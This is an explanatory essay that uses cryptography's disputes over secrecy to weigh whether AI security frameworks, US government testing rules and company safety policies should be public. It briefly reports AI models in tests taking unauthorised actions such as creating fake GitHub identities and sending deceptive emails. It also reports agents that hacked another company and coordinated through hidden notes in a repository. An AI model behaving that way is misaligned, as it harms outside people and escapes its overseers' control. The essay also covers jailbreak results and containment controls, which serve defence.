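# Should AI security frameworks be public? The evidence from cryptography's disputes over secrecy

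## Secret keys, secret designs and the parts of an AI security framework

An AI security framework is a set of rules and controls for protecting a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) from theft, limiting its misuse, containing it and testing it. AI companies write these frameworks for their own models, and in 2026 the US government wrote one too. Some frameworks are available to anyone online, while others are restricted. The White House planned to show its framework only to participating companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

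When a government or a company writes rules for securing a powerful AI model, its own engineers have to read them, but it must also decide who else should. The candidates include rival developers, academics who look for flaws in such systems, allied governments and the public. Each extra reader might spot a mistake, but might also be a thief or pass information to one. Cryptographers, who study codes and ciphers, have argued over the same choice since the nineteenth century, and people debating AI security have adopted much of their vocabulary.

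### Ciphers, keys and Kerckhoffs's principle

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. The method is called the algorithm. The key is a short secret that determines how the algorithm works for one group of users. Julius Caesar wrote to his friends by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving the letters is the algorithm, and the number of places is the key. With a key of three, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN.

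Caesar's cipher protects nothing once the enemy knows the algorithm, because it has only 25 keys and a clerk can try them all in an afternoon. A better algorithm replaces each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet. This gives about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, far too many to try by hand, but the cipher is still weak because letter frequencies help a codebreaker read it. The most frequent letter in a French message is nearly always E, so a codebreaker finds the symbol for E first and uses it to work out the others. A cipher therefore needs both many possible keys and an algorithm that can't be broken without trying them all.

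Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, worked through such weaknesses in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an article for French officers. He distinguished a cipher for a few people exchanging letters for a short time from a system that must serve a whole army indefinitely. For the army he listed six requirements, among them that the system be portable and that it work over the telegraph. The second of the six, which became famous, is that a system must not "demand secrecy" and may "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English wording that Gantmann and Akhawe reprint in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. Kerckhoffs's principle, as modern cryptographers call it, is that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

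Kerckhoffs used the word "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, such as its tables, code dictionaries and machines, but not the key. He argued that if too many people held such material, every skirmish in which one of them took part could put a copy in enemy hands. During Napoleon's war in Spain, he recalled, a Spaniard stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Because the system had to be kept secret, almost only the commanders-in-chief in the French army of his day could use enciphered messages, and the junior officers who also needed to send secret orders went without.

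The American mathematician Claude Shannon turned the requirement into a mathematical assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He pictured a cipher as a machine that can perform a family of transformations, with controls that select one of them. The setting of the controls is the key. Key *i* selects the transformation *T*ᵢ, which turns the message *M* into the enciphered text *E* = *T*ᵢ*M*. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". This meant that the enemy knows all the transformations and the probability of each key, but not which key is in use. Cryptographers call this assumption Shannon's maxim.

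Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and he gave two answers. The first was to count that ignorance as part of the key. If the enemy is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message, the choice among the three is one more setting on the machine. Hiding the type adds less protection than lengthening the key, since three possible types multiply the enemy's work by at most three, while one more random letter in the key multiplies the number of keys by 26. His second answer was that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and hence safe, and also realistic in the long run, since designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. Shannon also considered a machine with only one setting, which offers no secrecy because anyone who knows the machine knows as much as the intended recipient.

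The key is the right thing to hide because it is easier to replace than the design. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course, notes that algorithms are hard to change and secrets are hard to keep. Users can replace a leaked key by agreeing on a new one, which can take minutes on a modern network, but a leaked design exposes everyone who relies on it at once. If one of a thousand officers loses a codebook, the army has to print and deliver a thousand new ones, and until they arrive the enemy can read every message encoded with the old one.

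This argument works only if users can replace the key. Gantmann and Akhawe point out that readers tend to forget Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Kerckhoffs thought this was harder than it sounded. Some officers defended weak ciphers because the army could always switch keys, but he called that a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign. Computers have made it easy to change a cipher's key, but whether the safeguards on an AI model have anything like a key is a separate question.

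Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to build as though the enemy had the plans. It does not require them to publish, though that is one of two claims often wrongly attributed to it. An organisation can follow the principle and still keep its plans secret. Shannon's own work, for example, began as a 1945 technical report classified CONFIDENTIAL (Diffie, 2015). Kerckhoffs himself went further than the principle. He wanted the ministry to give up secret methods altogether, teach its system openly in the military schools and let neighbouring countries copy it if they liked. That was advice about how to run an army's cipher service, and it needs a separate justification.

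Hiding a design can help, despite the other claim that it never does. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) call the intuition behind hiding technically correct, because if engineers build a system as well as they can and then keep its workings secret, an attacker has to spend time working them out. They object to security by obscurity, which means relying on a design's secrecy for protection. That protection fails all at once when the secret gets out, and it creates false confidence until then. They also say that the modern preference for openness doesn't require anyone to disclose every detail of a system.

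### The six parts of a framework

An AI security framework contains very different kinds of documents, so whether the whole framework should be public is too coarse a question. A single company may hold a password, a floor plan and a policy that fits on a web page. Most of what governments and developers write falls into six parts.

1. Rules and thresholds settle which models a framework covers and what a developer must do once a model reaches a given capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company published in 2023, is an example: it ties stricter safety requirements to more dangerous capabilities.

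2. Catalogues of security controls list the protective measures an organisation should have in place. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a draft catalogue that builds on a general list from NIST, the US standards agency. Among its entries are networks with no outside connection, interlocking double doors, and a rule that no one works alone in the rooms from which staff can reach the model.

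3. The detailed working of safeguards and containment is what an engineer needs in order to build or defeat a particular measure. Safeguards stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help; containment limits what a model can reach or do. The research organisation RAND (2024), in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, recommends placing a privately known string of text ahead of each user's request, to make the model harder to manipulate. Anyone can read the recommendation. The string itself belongs to the detailed working.

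4. Test questions and benchmarks measure what a model can do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, as FAS describes in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.

5. Results, incident reports and vulnerability reports record how models and defences performed. OpenAI's confirmation that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 is an incident report of the plainest kind.

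6. Keys and credentials open the locks. The obvious example is the cryptographic key that decrypts a stored model. RAND would have a protected area inside the chip generate that key and never let it out.

This list deliberately omits the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model. The framework protects the weights much as a cipher protects a message. They are secret, but unlike the owner of a key, their owner cannot cancel a stolen copy and issue a new one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that many of the limits on a model's use are in the weights themselves, so a thief could remove those limits and pass on an unrestricted version. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with a reported $78 million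 to train OpenAI's GPT-4. A government or company can publish every rule for guarding the weights while keeping the weights themselves secret.

The six parts range from those that resemble Kerckhoffs's keys to those that resemble his designs. Keys and credentials are at one end because they are short and their owners can replace them quickly. Buildings are at the other. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures such as facility construction and special hardware because organisations must plan them years ahead and cannot add them in a hurry. If a building's safety depended on keeping its layout secret, one leaked drawing would do damage that took years to repair.

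Even within a single catalogue, some controls survive publication and others do not. RAND gives the example of a server that holds the weights and can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate a thief would need about 285 years to carry off one terabyte, a size that some frontier models had already reached in 2024. RAND advises planning as if a tenth of the data would be enough, which still leaves 28 years. Reading about the limit does nothing to widen the channel. A honeypot is another matter. It is a decoy, for instance a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, with an alarm that goes off when somebody opens the files. It works only on an intruder who takes it for the real thing, so RAND would keep even most employees from knowing where the decoys are. (Many of the experts RAND consulted doubted that honeypots work at all.)

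Control catalogues already separate each control from the details of how it works. The SL5 draft, for example, calls for closer monitoring of staff who have more access to the model, but leaves the monitoring techniques and alert thresholds to a separate document.

### RAND's five security levels

The common scale for describing how much protection a system has comes from RAND's 2024 report on theft of model weights. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system can probably keep out. RAND gives a sample list of controls for each level, and each list includes everything in the levels below it.

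| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the controls RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, encryption keys in a managed store, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | No direct reading of the weights even for authorised staff, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
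| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, no phones near the machines, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, eight independent layers |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at SL5, the top of the scale, as the equivalent of a thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

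RAND built the scale from documents and from interviews with some 30 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop anybody, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. The levels therefore describe attackers more reliably than they prescribe defences, and RAND warns against treating its lists as a complete standard. The scale also excludes escape by the model itself and misuse by people with legitimate access, so a company could reach SL4 and still run a model that helps paying customers build weapons. The SL5 draft treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat but so far has no controls specific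 to it.

At SL4, RAND adds secrecy as a control, recommending that a company designate important details of its weight-security system as sensitive, store the documents securely and discuss the system only in secure places. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle because the secrecy supplements protections meant to work without it. At the same level, RAND requires four layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other three have failed completely.

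### Four degrees of secrecy

The word "secret" is as imprecise as "framework". Documents about AI security have four degrees of secrecy, which differ in who may read them and who can change that.

Anyone can read a public document without asking permission or signing anything. The SL5 draft is public and invites criticism from AI companies, government agencies and security researchers.

A document shared in confidence goes to chosen outsiders who agree not to pass it on. RAND's SL3 list includes such an arrangement, in which the company hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives that team the design and the code. The terms can be much tighter. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that when the White House showed companies its framework in August 2026, it did not let them scan or photograph the document.

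A trade secret is business information that has value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Hall and colleagues note that AI companies have mostly preferred to hide how they collect data and how they train and fine-tune their models. The motive is commercial, but the same file may also matter for security, and an outsider often cannot tell why a company is hiding it. The company can publish a trade secret whenever it likes, but it then permanently loses the legal protection.

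The government restricts classified information to people who have a security clearance and need the material, and leaking it can lead to prison. Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A developer that learns the threshold cannot choose to make the threshold public.

Many government documents are unclassified but not released to the public. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the order does not classify the White House framework, but an official told the outlet that unclassified status did not guarantee the framework would be circulated. Some US government information has a formal middle status, "controlled unclassified information", with its own handling rules for contractors. RAND borrows those rules for SL3.

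Documents can also move from one degree of secrecy to another. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and publish their report a few months later.

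## What is published and what is withheld in 2026

The US programme for reviewing frontier models involves all four degrees of secrecy. The presidential order behind it is public, the tests are classified, selected companies have seen the rules in confidence, and the models under review contain their developers' trade secrets.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, and the White House has published its full text. Most of it is about defending government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers. Its third section, on AI models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to produce a set of tests and a set of rules.

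The tests are classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the threshold for a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could in principle let an outside researcher see some results.

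The rules are a voluntary framework that the agencies were to design with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early. The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, not from the public launch, though press accounts often confuse the two. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

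The order's confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the framework protect the models that companies hand over, not the framework's text. The order also does not require the government to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* pointed out, so the administration was free to publish or withhold it.

Under the order, its third section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order also creates no rights that a court could enforce against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA director had misjudged its model could not sue under it.

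### CAISI stops publishing

The order gives NIST only a consulting role and does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing body. Until 2026, CAISI was the part of the US government that told the public how models performed. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its training to refuse, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Readers who distrusted a US agency's verdict on a Chinese rival could examine how it had reached these figures.

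In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If the instruction covered all of them, it went further than the executive order, which classifies only the assessment of cyber capabilities. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, for example, had also covered general performance, cost and political censorship.

By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match the administration's new name for AI. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre's independence matters more when it withholds its work, because readers then can't check its evaluations against the evidence.

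Britain, by contrast, has published results from its tests. In July 2026 its AI Security Institute tested the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and by early August it had disclosed that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) attributes 17 of these to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. They included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute admitted that it had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards for the test, so the disclosure embarrassed it to some degree, as well as the two American companies.

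### The framework that companies saw in August

The US government was reviewing AI models before it had a framework for doing so. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market, then worked with the company on stronger security before making them available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, as Forlini reported. The framework was supposed to formalize these arrangements.

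The 60 days ended on 1 August. An official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and on 4 August the White House held meetings to discuss it with industry. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, but one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when the framework itself came up. It was unclear that week whether the framework was finished. Axios described it as recently completed, while Forlini wrote of a current draft and a possible further meeting.

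The White House gave no reason for withholding the unclassified framework and declined to comment to Axios. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice or something else.

People who attended have described parts of it to reporters. Nolan reports that it applies to closed-source models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national-security risk. A source familiar with the briefing told her that the government had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials asked companies to submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. A mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will run the reviews.

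The most important word in the document may be "closed-source", because it appears to exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. American companies that release weights are unsure whether they could submit a model, so they can't plan properly. Some see an advantage in having fewer hurdles, while others fear that customers will prefer a closed model that the government has looked at.

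During the 30 days of review, the government would reportedly keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit employees' access. Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's own staff might have to stop using their model, or use it less, while officials examine it. That would be a large change, since companies routinely use unreleased models internally. But this reading depends on one reported phrase about "employees", and the full text would probably make clear whose employees it means.

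The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News covered it again in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, a coalition asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). By early December, there was still no sign of a release or a full leak.

### What outsiders cannot settle without the text

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal-affairs site Lawfare on 13 October, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. A bar on sharing could affect allies such as Britain, whose institute was testing American models in July. It could end that work or delay it until after release. Nobody outside the process knows whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. When Axios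 asked, the European Union declined to comment and the British government did not reply.

Outsiders will find it hardest to judge whether the framework is really voluntary. The legal position is fairly clear. Just Security, another legal analysis site, argues that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Critics reply that the administration can apply pressure without a statute. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly described it as a "de facto licensing regime".

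The Anthropic episode in June gives the critics some support, because it showed that the government could take a model off the market by other means. It doesn't prove their case, since those controls came from a different legal power. The missing evidence is the framework's wording on what happens to a developer that declines to submit a model, or that submits one and rejects the advice. If there are no consequences, Just Security's account is nearly complete. But the framework is much less voluntary if a company that refuses can lose government contracts or its export permissions.

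Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework instead of what she called "the national security apparatus".

### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September the administration made a second agreement with AI companies, and this time published it. Trump posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on Truth Social. It has two pages, one of them for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House was calling SpaceX in its announcements by December. Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, is not among them.

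The accord describes four layers of control. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and that prevent the models from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the problems get fixed.

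None of this is law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves, so Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The text does allow that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

The accord contains no technical detail, so the signatories gave up little by publishing it. For instance, it requires controls on hacking but does not specify how strong they must be, so readers cannot tell whether any company's current controls would comply. The companies must supply that detail in standards they write later.

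The accord also had no dates. Officials and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December, and the White House published them on X that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

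It is not clear whether the public will be able to read the minimum standards. In the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to "announce" a process for their controls by the end of December, which implies something public. But their January commitment is to "having in place" minimum internal standards, which a company could meet with a document that only its staff, auditor and directors see. The reported commitments do not require anyone to publish the audits either.

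### The documents that are open

The most demanding security standard in the field is also one of the most accessible. The SL5 Task Force put its draft, which has 43 controls, online in May 2026. The group could publish the list without defeating the controls because it leaves out the sensitive details.

NIST also opened its draft Special Publication 800-239, on the security of AI data centres, to public comment, as it ordinarily does with security guidance. Anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, can download a draft and send in objections. In 2026, then, NIST was inviting public criticism of its data centre guidance while CAISI, its testing centre, reportedly had instructions not to publish what it had learned about models.

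AI companies publish their own rules too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, work much like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind's 2025 version recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each dangerous capability. A reader can therefore learn how strong the security is supposed to be, but not how it works or whether the company has implemented it.

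Incident reports have become surprisingly detailed. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, two OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in back to early May, when AI agents struggling with assigned security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Nolan reports that the notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and handed over work. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during tests. These companies chose how much to disclose, and outsiders cannot know which incidents they left out.

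### What the law requires companies to publish

A California statute, a New York statute and a European code of practice now limit that choice. All three require companies to publish some information and let them make some cuts, but they differ on who may see what a company has cut.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write a frontier AI framework, follow it, and post it on its website. The framework has to explain, among other things:

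- how the company sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk;
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft;
- how it responds to serious incidents;
- how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators.

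The company may cut material from these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe in the published version what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the uncut text for five years. For example, a company that limits how fast data can leave its servers could say that the limit exists, remove the number, and note that it had removed a technical setting that would help an intruder. A company that had learned the NSA's classified threshold could cut that too.

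Enforcement is the weak point, because a company decides for itself which redactions are necessary and does not have to send the unredacted version to any official. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for firms of this size. Companies must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But these reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, the first due in 2027.

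California's SB 53 may also make part of the January standards public. If a company covered by the law has signed the White House accord and adopts new controls against catastrophic risk, its published framework should describe the approach, but it need not reproduce the internal standard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to publish a safety protocol with "appropriate redactions", on grounds such as public safety, trade secrets and privacy. State officials could request a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Like California's law, the amended act requires developers to publish a framework and explain any redactions. It sets a shorter deadline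 for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both states' laws face some risk from the federal government, because an executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

The European Union, by contrast, puts disclosure to the regulator ahead of disclosure to the public. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to meet those duties. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and a report on each model. It publishes only summaries, and only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out anything that would undermine its safeguards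 or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require it to mark these omissions or explain them to readers.

Signing the Code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. But the Act's duties are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

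The public in California can therefore see that a company has left something out of its published framework and read a reason for it, but cannot be sure that any official has looked at the missing part. In Europe an official holds the full text, but the public may not notice that anything is missing. The European arrangement is better for checking whether a secret control works, provided that the AI Office has enough staff to read what it receives. California's is better for noticing when a company starts to withhold more than it used to.

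Neither approach applies to the White House framework, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code bind developers and do not require the US government to publish its own rules or explain why it withholds them. At the start of December 2026, the six parts of a framework were published or withheld as follows.

| Part of a framework | Who publishes it | Who withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | Large developers, in their safety frameworks, with explained cuts under SB 53 | The White House (its voluntary framework); the NSA and partner agencies (the threshold for covered frontier models) |
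| Catalogues of security controls | RAND, the SL5 Task Force and NIST | Possibly the six signatories of the accord, which have made no reported promise to publish their minimum standards |
| Detailed working of safeguards and containment | Developers, in outline only | Developers, as trade secrets or for security; SB 53 and the EU Code both allow it |
| Test questions and benchmarks | Academic researchers and some developers | The NSA and partner agencies, whose cyber benchmarking is classified |
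| Results, incident reports and vulnerability reports | Britain's AI Security Institute; developers, in model reports and accounts of incidents | CAISI, reportedly, since June 2026; California, which keeps individual incident reports confidential |
| Keys and credentials | Nobody | Everyone who holds them |

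## The case for publishing

People who want AI security frameworks to be public give four main reasons. Outsiders find errors that the authors missed, and other developers can adopt a published standard. Publication also lets citizens hold the rule-maker to account, while secrecy favours the firms allowed to read the rules.

The arguments about errors and common standards both rest on the claim that openness leads to stronger defences, so evidence about broken secret ciphers can support or weaken them. The arguments about accountability and competition do not depend on that evidence. A secret rule could work perfectly and still be unfair to a company whose rivals had read it.

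### Security by transparency

Computer security replaced obscurity with an approach that Hall and colleagues call "security by transparency." Designers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, invite outsiders to look for flaws, and decide case by case what to disclose and to whom. Hall and colleagues defend three parallels between this approach and what AI needs.

The first concerns systems too complex to describe completely, which engineers build in both fields. Security engineers cope by writing a threat model, which states which attackers a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which threats it does not cover. RAND's security levels, for instance, leave out escape by the AI model itself. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers have been better at stating what their systems guarantee than what they don't. They want threat models complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat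 can check whether it is covered. Outsiders can do this only if they can read the document.

Both fields also gain from having many people look for flaws. Software makers used to respond to reports of flaws with legal threats, but many now pay for such reports through "bug bounties". AI companies are at an earlier stage. Many prominent AI tools have terms of service that forbid or discourage the tests that would reveal flaws, and some researchers have been told to cut parts of their findings.

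Few people can judge whether a bank's encryption or an AI model is safe, but they often have to rely on it anyway. They depend on specialists to judge for them. Most citizens would never read a published framework, but that is no reason to withhold it as long as independent specialists would read it.

Hall and colleagues admit the comparison has limits. A cipher's design is separate from the private messages it protects, but a model's training data shapes its behaviour and can sometimes leak out of it, so full openness about a model may expose personal or copyrighted material. Publishing the measures developers use to judge a model can also make them easier to game. A company could train its model to pass a published safety test without making the model safer. Hall and colleagues see no good parallel to this in security. They also say their subject is transparency in AI generally, not the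 security of AI systems, so their paper supports openness about how models are built and tested more directly than openness about a data centre's defences.

### Errors that the authors miss

The security argument for publishing is older than the current debate about AI. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, network researchers Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that open analysis of ciphers had repeatedly exposed weaknesses their designers had missed. They added that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited, and that revealing it lets users protect themselves. Attackers already trade knowledge of flaws for status.

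Their example was a paper Bellovin wrote in 1990 describing an attack on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. He withheld it until 1995. Attackers learned of the problem long before most defenders did, and Bellovin and Bush thought the secrecy had probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system. Even so, they favoured giving a manufacturer a short private warning before publication. They wrote their text as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, but it expired without becoming an official document.

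The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier made a similar case to the general public in *Internet Shield* (2003). He described a weakness in master-key locks, which let a caretaker open every office in a building with one key. Anyone with a single office key and access to its lock could make a master key. Locksmiths had known this for more than a century without telling their customers. Some thieves evidently knew such tricks too. In 1994, one made his own master key to a set of hotel safe-deposit boxes and stole $1.5 million in jewels. Safer locks existed, but customers did not know that the ordinary ones were weak, so few bought them.

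The same essay discusses a case that is harder for Schneier's position. Six months before the Slammer worm spread across the internet in 2003, a researcher published code that exploited the same flaw in Microsoft's database software, which may have helped the worm's author. Schneier replied that Microsoft had released a patch when the flaw became public, and that companies had often denied that flaws existed before researchers routinely published them. His reply is persuasive for software, which users can patch in minutes, but weaker for flaws that take years to fix, such as those in a badly designed building.

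Hall and colleagues add an example from data protection. Companies and governments once assumed that they could safely publish personal records after removing the names, but from around 2000 researchers identified people in such datasets, including releases from AOL and Netflix. The published attacks made organisations more cautious and encouraged work on differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. Openness corrected the mistake but left people in the data exposed, because nobody could recall the records.

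Publication does not guarantee that anyone will examine the design. In the longer version of their paper, Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the flaws promptly. Schneier (2002) argued in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* that publishing a design helps when a large group of people is able and willing to evaluate it. He saw little point in publishing the design of a panic button for airliner cockpits if no such group existed. Plenty of academics and security firms already test AI safeguards, but far fewer people have the experience to judge defences against the most capable states, and many of those who do already work for governments.

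### A standard that others can use

Schneier's other condition was that people on the same side need to build similar systems and can learn from one another's mistakes. Cryptography meets this condition well. A bank that needs a cipher can use a published design that experts have attacked for years instead of inventing its own. Hall and colleagues describe the wider result, in which hardware makers, programmers and network operators build the same practices into their products and protect even users who know nothing about those practices.

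A public AI security framework could do something similar. A young company could start from the SL5 Task Force's catalogue instead of designing its own controls, and an auditor could judge several companies against the same list. An insurer or a government customer would also know what a supplier meant by claiming to have reached SL3. These benefits require the documents to reach everyone who might use them, including companies that do not exist yet, and a confidential briefing for today's largest developers can't do that.

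But a published framework reaches adversaries too. Schneier thought the US government was right to keep its missile guidance algorithms classified, since few friendly outsiders could use them and potential enemies could. AI security falls between missiles and banking. Many friendly developers need to protect their models, and some of that protection benefits everyone. If a Chinese company stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model, for example, Americans are safer too. The benefit to Americans is less obvious if an American framework also helps that company keep out American spies.

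### Holding the rule-maker to account

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government kept secret the standards behind its colour-coded terrorism alerts and the profiles it used to pick out airline passengers. Schneier accepted in 2003 that this kept the information from terrorists, but objected that citizens, to whom the government answers, could not judge whether the measures worked. *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (Schneier, 2004) applied the same reasoning to companies. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to keep reports of telephone network failures secret, but Schneier argued that public reports forced telephone companies to improve and let customers compare them.

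The campaign to publish the White House framework rests mainly on this kind of argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and 27 other organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They argued that the public should know the terms because the government was gaining early access to the most powerful models, and with it the power to deny or restrict public access. They added that Congress needed the text because it was considering laws on the same subject.

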